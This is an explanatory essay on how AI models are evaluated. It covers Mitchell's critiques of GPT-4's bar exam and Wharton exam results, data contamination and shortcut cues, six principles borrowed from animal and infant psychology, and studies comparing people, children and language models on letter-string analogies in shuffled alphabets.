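Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and took 287.6 as the average for first-time candidates, which is twice their published average on the multiple-choice part. He then worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The formula is σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ the average and *z* the position on a standard bell curve that has the same share of people below it as failed the exam. On this curve about 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 31% score below 270, the commonest pass mark. So 69 in every 100 pass, GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69, and that is 45%. (The summary of the article gives the 48th percentile, which in its tables is the value for a score of 300.)

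Katz and Bommarito rejected the conclusion in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are unusually weak. Martínez has the better case on this point, though his two estimates depend on scores following a bell curve.

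He also questioned the essay score. Official graders train for the task, use a detailed rubric and mark blind. The researchers did not report using a rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland that had no published scores, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Similar faults were common in exam studies. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) criticized most of them for leaving out unsuitable questions, such as those with images, and for often not grading blind.

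Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right on average, against 75.7% in the original study. It got 70.9% when he wrote only "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings he had found. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. OpenAI's figure for the whole exam was too high, but on the multiple-choice half GPT-4 could do better than OpenAI reported.

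These models and their scores are now out of date. The case is still useful because anyone who reads that an AI system beats 90% of people needs to know which people it was compared with.

### Data contamination

Mitchell's first objection in the July column is data contamination, meaning that a model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them. An examiner can assume that a human candidate has not already seen the questions, but nobody outside OpenAI could assume this about GPT-4 because the company would not describe its training data.

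The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented evidence from programming problems in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a programmer, gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and failed every one they tried from after 12 September. Differences in difficulty would not explain such a sudden change. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

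OpenAI had checked for contamination. Its researchers removed spaces and symbols from each test question, took three random stretches of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. If any stretch appeared there, they discarded the question and recalculated the score. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy", and Mitchell repeated this in her column. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. That is a little too strong, because a long question with two new numbers still has many unchanged stretches of 50 characters, but the method would miss a paraphrase.

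All this proves that GPT-4 could reproduce solutions from its training data, but not that contamination raised the scores OpenAI published. For Codeforces, OpenAI had used recent problems and reported a poor result. The bar exam was probably uncontaminated too, since OpenAI used the July 2022 paper, which was written after GPT-4's training data ended. Mitchell was fair to claim only a "reasonable possibility" of contamination in the other tests.

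One exam result suggests that contamination doesn't fully explain how well models do on exams. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on that year's JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The exam paper came out on 4 June 2023, almost three months after GPT-4, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers left out the 37 questions with images, and GPT-4 scored 49 out of 229 marks on the 65 text-only questions, equivalent to 77 out of the full 360. The top 20% of candidates that year began at about 70 marks and the top 10% at about 97, so GPT-4 would have landed between the 80th and 90th percentiles. But it got only about a fifth of the marks, so its percentile reflects the difficulty of the exam at least as much as its grasp of physics, chemistry and mathematics.

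A new exam has no exact copies of questions in a model's training data, but it can still have near copies, because examiners write fresh questions every year to the same pattern. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for piecing together an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data, which a model may do on such an exam. This is hard to separate from ordinary learning, but testers can look for the boundary by moving the questions further from the pattern and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

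### Reworded questions and shortcuts

Mitchell's rewritten Wharton question was a very small test of this kind, because she changed only one question and the chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor cited her result as a possible symptom of memorisation and wrote that a more elaborate experiment would be valuable. A reader of AI Snake Oil commented that GPT-4 had answered the same rewritten question correctly every time in a few tries. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised her version, because she published it 17 months after the model's training data ended. This particular failure therefore seems to have lasted about five weeks, until the next model came out.

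Mitchell also gave GPT-4 a variant of a physical reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had used as evidence that the model "attains a form of general intelligence". She writes that it "failed badly", though this result is again from a single item.

The column also describes other researchers' work with "false-belief" tasks, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She cannot see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-4 correctly answered that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. It solved nearly all of 40 such tasks, and the researcher who tried them took this as evidence that GPT-4 could understand other people's beliefs. A second group then ran controlled experiments with the same tasks. One could, for instance, make the bag transparent, so that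 Sam sees the popcorn and the right answer changes. The second group concluded that the models relied on "shallow heuristics". Their evidence is much stronger than Mitchell's own checks because they tested many items and changed them systematically.

A shortcut is a different fault because it lies in the test. The BERT language model could do well on an argument test by noticing words such as "not". Mitchell's other example is a program that identified malignant tumours in photographs of skin. Its designers discovered that it used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Photographs of harmless tumours mostly had no ruler, presumably because doctors measure tumours that worry them.

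The column gives no figures for the ruler, but a made-up example shows how accurate a program can be by relying on such a cue. Suppose 80% of the malignant tumours in a collection of pictures appear beside a ruler and only 20% of the harmless ones do. A program that looks for rulers and ignores the skin gets 80% of the pictures right. It gets 80% again on more pictures from the same collection, so the usual precaution of testing on unseen pictures does not reveal the problem. The program will do no better than chance in a clinic that puts a ruler beside every tumour.

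Essay questions and calculations like Terwiesch's leave less room for cues like these than multiple choice does, where the right option must be on the page. Students use cues too, and many have learnt to pick the longest option when they don't know the answer. Examiners know these tricks and can write questions to defeat them, but they have had little practice with the cues used by a network trained on much of the web.

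### What an exam score predicts

Even if an exam were new, free of accidental cues and graded blind, Mitchell would still ask whether a model's score means what a person's would. This is a question of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. Employers care about a law graduate's bar exam because people who pass it can generally do other things that lawyers do. Mitchell argues that nobody had established the same for language models.

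Martínez gives reasons to doubt it for the bar exam. The exam covers general law rather than any state's law, and lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates may not bring books, but GPT-4 has in effect absorbed a library. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he adds that the essays, where GPT-4 was weakest, are closer to a lawyer's daily work.

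*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using the same three tests for models and practising doctors. The models generally beat the doctors on multiple-choice questions. They did worse overall on clinical cases, where only the best model, DeepSeek-R1, matched Group C, which seems to have been the least experienced group of doctors. The third test involved questioning a patient, played by an AI system, about symptoms and history, and even the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did worse than Group C. The researchers suggest that the models lacked experience of diagnosis as a process that unfolds over time.

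The interview results were the opposite of what the multiple-choice results suggested, which supports Mitchell. But both of the leading models were early reasoning models that have long since been replaced, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The patient was also a program, whereas doctors are used to interviewing people.

Models' exam results have kept improving. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (2025), researchers tested models on the 2024 PNA, a Portuguese exam for doctors who want to train as specialists. The best model got 136 of 150 questions right, compared with 135 for the best student and 101 for the median student. The models averaged 118, a little under the 122 of a student at the 95th percentile. It is no longer reasonable to dispute that these systems can pass exams written for people.

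The same researchers then combined each model's accuracy with its price and its risk of contamination, and offered the result as a measure of "overall practical utility" for uses such as those in clinics. They deserve credit for counting contamination, but they inferred usefulness in clinics from exam results, and that inference fails in the general-practice comparison.

People go on using such tests because they are cheap and a computer can mark them. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that most standard benchmarks measure abilities few people use a language model for, such as solving school mathematics problems. He cites a review of AI in law which found that the abilities that would matter most there are the hardest to measure.

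### Six principles from research on animals and infants

Mitchell proposes instead to test machines the way psychologists test subjects who cannot explain themselves. The six principles in her NeurIPS talk and *AI Magazine* article build on an essay by the developmental psychologist Michael Frank. Her newsletter post, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives an example of each principle.

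Mitchell's first rule is "Be aware of your own anthropomorphic cognitive biases." She showed her audience photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, the monkey's expression signifies terror, and the robot is running a program that responds to human expressions. People react to all three in much the same way before they have thought about it, and she thinks an exam grade can have the same effect.

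The next principle, which she thinks is perhaps the most important, is to be sceptical of other people's hypotheses and one's own, and to design control experiments that could reveal another explanation. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904 because he could apparently do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composer of a piece of music by tapping a hoof. His trainer was not cheating, because Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry decided that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learnt to read the slight changes of expression that people make when the right number of taps arrives, which Pfungst himself could not stop making even when he tried.

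Psychologists go through the same process with babies. In 2007 researchers showed infants a play performed by wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill, and a triangle pushed it up or a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it got to the top. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the square, the infants preferred the square. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. In 2015 the leader of the first study replied that the second group's version might have made it harder for infants to see what the circle was trying to do. A 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

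Mitchell is more interested in how the researchers argued than in who was right about babies. Each side designed an experiment that could show the other was wrong. She finds this rare in AI research, where reviewers dismiss such work as incremental.

Her third principle is "Design novel variations of stimuli or benchmark items to test robustness and generalization." She illustrates it with her own experiments on letter-string analogies, in which she changes the order of the alphabet. Frank, whose version she had already recommended in the 2023 column, separates two kinds of variation. One rewords the same item to see whether the answer is stable. The other changes the underlying idea step by step, as a teacher might to see whether a child has understood a lesson.

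Mitchell finds it strangest that AI researchers neglect the principle "Be curious about mechanisms underlying performance". Many young children can recognise numerals and count aloud before they understand that the words stand for quantities. Psychologists have learnt a good deal about how children think of numbers by designing clever tasks, though they know little about what happens in the children's neurons. Mitchell thinks behavioural experiments can similarly help explain language models while the study of their internals is young.

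The fifth principle, "Consider performance vs. competence," means asking whether a test prevents a subject from showing an ability it has, which can help a machine's case. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants under about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they did not know it still existed. Many later researchers think the infants do know but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which small language models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones but did poorly when asked to judge the grammar. She has since applied the distinction to grid puzzles.

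Finally, she asks researchers to "Analyze failure types, and embrace 'negative' results". If a model gets 88% on a test, she would study the 12% it got wrong. In one study, GPT-4 made more mistakes on a task whose right answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer, an effect of its training to predict text. In April 2023, Mitchell, Ryan Burnell and others had already asked researchers to publish results for each test item as well as the total, in the *Science* article "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI". When Mitchell was a student, she and a colleague tried to confirm a well-known hypothesis of their adviser's about genetic algorithms. They failed, and wrote several papers explaining why.

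Mitchell presents these rules as borrowed from psychology, where they are already familiar. The practical difficulty is time, since the argument about the babies took 17 years and AI companies replace their models within months. Her own rewritten exam question had apparently stopped working by the time most people heard about it. She complains that people use the speed of progress to dismiss negative results. The variants and controls last longer than any single result, because researchers can run them again on each new model, provided they keep some of them private.

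### The principles applied to the Wharton exam

Terwiesch printed his questions with ChatGPT's answers, so his exam is a good place to try the principles out.

Terwiesch's comment on the iron-ore answer is an example of anthropomorphic bias. He wrote that ChatGPT had "clearly understood" the idea of a bottleneck, as he would naturally think of a student who wrote that answer, but the evidence looked different two questions later.

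That question was about a plant that processes cranberries. Every hour 1,500 barrels arrive, 70% of them harvested wet and 30% dry, and the two kinds go through partly different steps. ChatGPT correctly named the dryer as the bottleneck, at 600 barrels an hour, but it got the capacity of the truck unloading station wrong. The station has five docks, and each truck carries 75 barrels and takes eight minutes to unload, so the station can handle 5 × 60/8 × 75, or 2,812.5 barrels an hour. ChatGPT instead multiplied five by eight by 75, which is the wrong method, and gave the result as 300 when the product is 3,000. If the station could handle only 300 barrels an hour, it would be the bottleneck, so ChatGPT's answer did not follow from its own working. Curiosity about mechanisms can reveal such errors. Terwiesch gave the answer a C at best, while a computer that marked only the final answer would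 have given it full marks.

ChatGPT may have seen the iron-ore question before, because it comes from a teaching case that Terwiesch published with a colleague in 2002. But ChatGPT made mistakes on the cranberry question, which comes from a 1974 Harvard case that business schools use more than any other for this kind of problem, so familiarity alone does not explain the grades. A proper control would be an equally difficult question about a plant that nobody had written about. Mitchell's reworded question is a first attempt at variation, but a proper test would need dozens of such questions, each repeated several times, with MBA students answering the same ones.

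As a hint, Terwiesch reminded ChatGPT of the difference between wet and dry berries. Its answer improved to a B-, though it still did not divide the 1,500 barrels into 1,050 wet and 450 dry. He was impressed by how well it used hints. But the improvement doesn't show whether ChatGPT had an ability that the exam failed to bring out, because Terwiesch knew the answer, and his hint revealed that the first attempt was wrong and where to look. Clever Hans also did best with people who knew the answer. One could check how much such cues matter by giving hints after correct answers too, or misleading ones, and seeing whether ChatGPT changed its answer.

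The last printed question was about voters who arrive at random, ten an hour, and use a voting machine for an average of five minutes each. ChatGPT calculated correctly that the machine would be busy 50 minutes in every hour, but then answered that each voter would wait 50 minutes. The standard formula gives 5 × (5/6)/(1/6), or 25 minutes. Together, the mistakes suggest that ChatGPT could handle one product moving steadily through one process, but failed when there were two products or when chance was involved. That information would be useful to a manager, but a grade of "B to B-" doesn't show it.

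### Past papers and useful answers

People who defend the exam results often reply that students prepare with past papers. This is true, and a student who has worked through a thousand old questions has also trained on material very like the test. Publishers sell official questions for this purpose, and Martínez bought his questions that way.

The difference is one of degree, and some of the criticism also applies to people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that professional exams already put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skill. But practising on past papers is harmless only as long as the score still supports the conclusion people draw from it. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an article from the British assessment company No More Marking, makes this argument with the example of a candidate who sees the paper the night before. Examiners disqualify that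 candidate because they can no longer learn anything from the score. For people who have practised in the ordinary way, generations of experience support the conclusion, and the exam has never been the only basis for the decision. A doctor who passes the written exam has also been to medical school and must still work for years under supervision. It makes little sense to start relying on the exam alone with language models, the candidates we know least about.

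The other reply is that an answer's usefulness does not depend on how the system arrived at it. Jonathan Choi, who led the Minnesota law exam study, thought ChatGPT on its own would be a "pretty mediocre law student". But in an interview that Gizmodo reported, he said he expected lawyers could use it for a rough first draft and become much more productive. On The Jim Rutt Show, Mitchell agreed that routine legal work of this sort had a good chance of going well with a person checking it. She would not let the system do it alone where the stakes are real, because its errors are unpredictable and it states them as confidently as everything else.

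So the reply is right when somebody checks each answer or has measured the system on a large sample of the actual work. The podcast's host proposed measuring GPT this way, by having law professors grade its briefs and those of first-year lawyers without knowing which was which. A law firm that ran this experiment could decide what to do with GPT's briefs without a theory of understanding. If a client then brought a case unlike any in the sample, the firm would need such a theory, or at least a good set of variants.

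## Letter-string analogies: do models reason or recall?

The reordered alphabets in Mitchell's NeurIPS talk belong to her oldest line of research, which began with Copycat. In one Copycat puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl, taking the rule to be "move the last letter one step along the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, but few people choose it.

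In some puzzles the obvious rule fails. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? The solver can't replace the last letter with its successor, because z has none. As Chen, Wang and Wang explain in *ARCANA* (2026), a solver may notice that abc begins the alphabet and xyz ends it, and so see the two strings as mirror images. "Last letter" then becomes "first letter", "successor" becomes "predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Hofstadter and Mitchell called this conceptual slippage.

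In their 2023 article, Mitchell and Krakauer describe analogy as one use of a concept. Somebody who has the concept of a successor can apply it to letters, house numbers or an unfamiliar list, which somebody who has only memorised that d follows c cannot do. Letter strings are a good way to test for this because they require almost no knowledge of the world, but Hofstadter and Mitchell published many of them decades ago, so a language model was probably trained on some of them, along with the answers.

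### GPT-3 against college students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu claimed in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. They gave it four kinds of problem "zero-shot", with no training on the task and no worked examples.

The letter strings were new puzzles in the Copycat style, with six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, deleting a doubled one or putting jumbled letters in order. In the harder ones, the second string also differed in form from the first, for instance with every letter doubled or the order reversed. The digit matrices were a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. An easy one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the answer is 6. The third kind of problem was to supply a missing word, as in "body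 is to feet as table is to what?" In the fourth, the solver read a story and chose which of two others had a more similar pattern of cause and effect.

| Task | People tested | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, writing the answer | 40 students | better (odds ratio 1.88) |
| Digit matrices, multiple choice | the same 40 | better (6.27) |
| Letter strings | 57 students | better (1.76) |
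| Missing words, main set | 57 online workers | as good or better |
| Stories | 54 students | worse (0.37) |

The odds of a right answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an odds ratio of 1.76 means that GPT-3 would have had about a 64% chance of solving a puzzle that half the students solved. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same types of letter string as the students did (a correlation of 0.7).

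Webb and colleagues listed several limits. GPT-3 did worse on letter-string puzzles worded as full sentences. It could match the parts of two stories about moving objects between containers, but then proposed mechanically absurd ways to move gumballs. Webb and colleagues still concluded that it could find and extend patterns in problems that were new to it. GPT-3 could not have memorised the digit matrices, because the team had invented them for the study.

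### The same puzzles in strange alphabets

The letter strings were more open to doubt, because the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had suggested a way to check such cases in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They created counterfactual tasks, which kept the reasoning in a task the same but changed one of its usual assumptions. A model should do about as well on the new version if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure depends on the usual conditions. The models they tested, including GPT-4, did worse but mostly still beat chance, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' ability came at least partly from procedures that did not transfer.

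Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the idea to letter strings in *Response* (2023). They shuffled the alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did poorly on both. Mitchell and Martha Lewis, who was then at the University of Bristol, ran a more systematic version of these tests for the 2024 Cognitive Science Society conference.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places. They made seven alphabets at each level of shuffling and wrote 420 puzzles per level, plus 420 for the ordinary alphabet. Another 40 puzzles used two invented "alphabets" of ten symbols. All the puzzles were of the simplest sort, in which the second string has the same form as the first. They recruited 136 people online, excluded two who failed attention checks, and gave each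 person 14 puzzles. They gave the same puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For both people and models, the relevant alphabet appeared above each puzzle.

One example, which Lewis and Mitchell discuss in their longer second study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), uses an alphabet that Hodel and West had shuffled completely. The puzzle needs only its first ten letters and its last six:

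`x y l k w b f z t n` … `p d i c s e`

If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? The strings look random without the list, where b, f, z and t are consecutive and n comes next. The change is the familiar one of replacing the last letter with the next letter in the list. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s.

Wrong answers to this puzzle can show how a solver reached them. A solver who goes back to using the ordinary alphabet will say p d i d, because d normally follows c. One who copies the change literally will say p d i n.

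People got 75.3% of all the puzzles right, GPT-3 got 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well no matter how many letters had moved, and also with symbols. The models did worse with the shuffled alphabets and even worse with the symbols. The further drop on symbols is the least certain part of the result, because each model's score on them is based on only 40 puzzles.

Even with the ordinary alphabet, people in this study generally did better than the models, contrary to what Webb and colleagues found. GPT-3's scores were close to those in the earlier study, but Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than the UCLA students Webb and colleagues had tested. So some of GPT-3's lead in the first study depended on which people it was compared with, as did GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam.

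Before giving the models the puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the alphabets by naming a letter and asking which one came next or before. GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-3.5 was much weaker at naming the previous letter when only two letters had moved, and got just 49% right in the cases that involved a moved letter.

They also sorted samples of the wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed some other rule that fitted the example, like ijd in the first puzzle, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If the samples are representative, accepting those answers as correct would raise people's accuracy to about 85% and GPT-4's to about 57%, so more lenient marking would hardly change the gap. The models also made mistakes that very few people made, such as using the ordinary alphabet when the puzzle supplied a different one.

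### Is the trouble only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), first posted in April 2024. They argue that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task, because the solver has to count precisely to convert each letter into its position in the new list. They say language models are known to count badly, so a model could fail at the counting and still be good at analogy.

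To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. On puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7% right. The version with code did about as well as people (99 people on puzzles with steps of one letter, and 97 others on steps of two). When told not to use code, it got only 22.5% right, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 write out its thoughts before answering helped a little, but it still did much worse than people.

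GPT-4 used the code to turn letters into numbers. In the puzzle above, b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9, b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10, and p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24. The last number goes up by one, to 25, which is s. Nobody had told GPT-4 to solve the puzzles this way. Webb and colleagues admit that people do not need a program to count a list, but they point out that people also solve hard problems by putting them into a more familiar form. Mitchell makes a similar allowance when she distinguishes performance from competence.

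Lewis and Mitchell dispute that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see that s follows c in a reordered alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had also excluded arithmetic from letter-string puzzles from the start, because they wanted to study analogy without it.

Comparing two results can settle part of the disagreement. In Lewis and Mitchell's check, GPT-4 could nearly always say which letter came after another. When Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were, it was right only 10.8% of the time, though the letters were never more than two places apart. The first ability is enough to apply the rule "take the next letter", but discovering the rule requires seeing that t and n are neighbours. Webb and colleagues call the second result a counting failure and treat it as separate from analogy. But most of the puzzle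 is recognising how t is related to n, so the failure is at least partly one of analogy.

According to Lewis and Mitchell, GPT-4 with code matched or beat people when the change was a step forward or back, an extra letter or a deleted repeat letter. It was less successful at sorting jumbled letters and at fixing a sequence with one wrong letter. Sorting a list by position is very easy for a program, so if counting were the only obstacle, code should have removed it for sorting too.

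Still, the experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling answers. Without a hint, it worked out that the puzzles depended on the letters' positions in a new list, and wrote a program that used those positions. A system that only looked for the closest puzzle in its training data would not be expected to do that.

### Harder strings, moved blanks and reordered stories

Lewis and Mitchell's second study (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) repeated three of Webb and colleagues' four tasks and added variants of each. For letter strings, they added the harder puzzles, in which the second string also differs from the first in one, two or three ways. The scores below are averages over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

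| | No extra difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

The first column is not a second confirmation of the conference paper. The number of answers and the models' scores are the same, so it is evidently the same data. The other columns are new, and they weaken the contrast. People were much worse at these puzzles too, and on the hardest ones neither people nor models did noticeably worse in a strange alphabet, because both were already doing badly. (GPT-3's figure in the second column leaves out the symbol puzzles and so flatters it.)

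The models did better than people on the original digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell made one set of variants by replacing the digits with symbols and another by moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (301 recruited) | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

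Replacing the digits barely changed the models' scores, but moving the blank lowered them by more than 30 points. GPT-4 could find the blank, locating it correctly in nine out of nine tries on a simple matrix. A likely explanation is that when the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to produce. When the blank is in the first row, the model has to work out the rule from what comes after it. Bad counting is a less plausible explanation for this drop than for the errors on shuffled alphabets, because moving the blank doesn't change the digits or the rules.

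The story task had only 18 problems, all from older psychological research. In one, a mule finds some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to get some to check, but cannot reach them. In the matching story, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but cannot afford them. In the incorrect option, the girl wants the records, cannot afford them and then tells herself that they are probably boring. The solver has to notice that the second girl has a different reason for her doubts.

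GPT-4 got all 18 right when the matching story came first and 13 when it came second. Webb and colleagues' data showed the same pattern, with 16 and 11. People scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the matching stories so they no longer followed the original sentence by sentence. GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72%, and people fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell say that with so few stories, it is hard to tell whether the rewriting hurt GPT-4 more than people. Accounts of the study tend to leave out that GPT-4 beat people on the original stories.

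The sharp falls in performance held up for simple letter strings and moved blanks, and the evidence for an order effect in stories is fairly convincing. The results for rewritten stories are inconclusive, and replacing digits with symbols did not hurt the models' performance.

### Children, adults and four models

Claire Stevenson, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, led a study of whether children can do what the models could not. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine from one Dutch school, 62 adults and four models. Mitchell was a co-author, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the study in 2026. Each person did five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, the same five in Greek letters and the same five with a list of symbols.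 The symbol list begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`, so if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` changes to `~ {`. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 62% | 46% |
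| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models beat the children in the ordinary alphabet, but the children beat all four with the symbols. The children were mediocre solvers, but they did equally well in all three alphabets. Including them makes this a better comparison than one with adults alone, because it separates skill at the puzzles from the ability to transfer that skill to another alphabet.

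The researchers then looked for the cause by testing the models on single steps. One test asked for the letter before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well on this in all three alphabets, but its scores on the analogies still fell. Another test isolated each rule in a very short analogy. Every model could repeat a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. All of them had trouble going back one place or forward two with the symbols.

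Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not form a usable representation of a new alphabet, even when the prompt listed its letters in order. The digit matrix results are consistent with this. The puzzles that replaced digits with symbols left out every rule that depended on order, and the models did as well on them as they had with digits. Together, the two studies suggest that the models of 2023 and 2024 struggled because they lacked a concept of order they could apply to any list, not because the symbols were unfamiliar.

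The mistakes also differed. The models copied the change literally, as in ijd, in 5% to 21% of their answers, which no adult or child did. Children's wrong answers were further from the expected answer than the models' were. For example, three children answered "m m" where the answer was "l l n n".

The study favored the models by giving them a worked example that people did not get and by reporting their results for the best of five wordings of the puzzles. But it also limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models could write almost nothing except the answer, while the children could take time to look along the list. The results suggest that the models could not transfer the skill when they had to answer almost immediately. Stevenson and colleagues go further by agreeing with an earlier claim that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human, but four models from 2024 are too few to support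 that.

### Newer models

All the models in these studies are now old, and none was a reasoning model in the current sense. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models out because they wanted to test the original claim about simple prompts. No published study seems to have tested a leading 2026 system on the shuffled alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's 2024 results for letter strings.

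The closest recent evidence is about small models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (September 2026) tested a model from Google's Gemma family and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. With two worked examples in the prompt, both models largely solved puzzles that move a letter one step forward, but they did worse at moving one back, as when bcd changes to acd. Gemma got the letter that had to change right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly. Stevenson and colleagues had also found this predecessor rule hard for models, and suggested that this makes sense for a system trained to predict what comes next. It was the hardest rule for the children as well.

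The best current systems can probably solve the simple puzzles, so the 2024 scores probably don't describe today's AI. A reasoning model can write out the list, find the letters and check its answer, and many can run code, which was enough for GPT-4 to solve the puzzles. But if a reasoning model succeeded, the reason could be the extra room to work rather than a better underlying ability. Researchers would need to test it with and without that room to know which explanation was right.

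Contamination is also less of a worry with these puzzles than with exams. Lewis and Mitchell have put their puzzles online, so newer models may have trained on them, but a tester can easily make new ones by reshuffling the alphabet, which has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orderings. A model could still have learned a general method for solving such puzzles, but that is roughly what a person does after a little practice.

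### What a fall in accuracy can show

The argument from counterfactual tasks is that a model with the general ability would do as well on the variant as on the original, so a model that does worse lacks the ability. This works only if the variant is no harder in any other way. Lewis and Mitchell's evidence for that is that people did equally well on both, but this shows only that the variant is no harder for people. A person can easily look along a printed list, but this may not be as easy for a network that must produce its answer at once.

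The same standard would also count against people in some cases. People's accuracy dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters in strings with one extra difference. It is more natural to conclude that a new alphabet takes up attention, and that a hard enough puzzle leaves none to spare, than that these people have no concept of a successor. Something similar could be true of a model on an easier puzzle.

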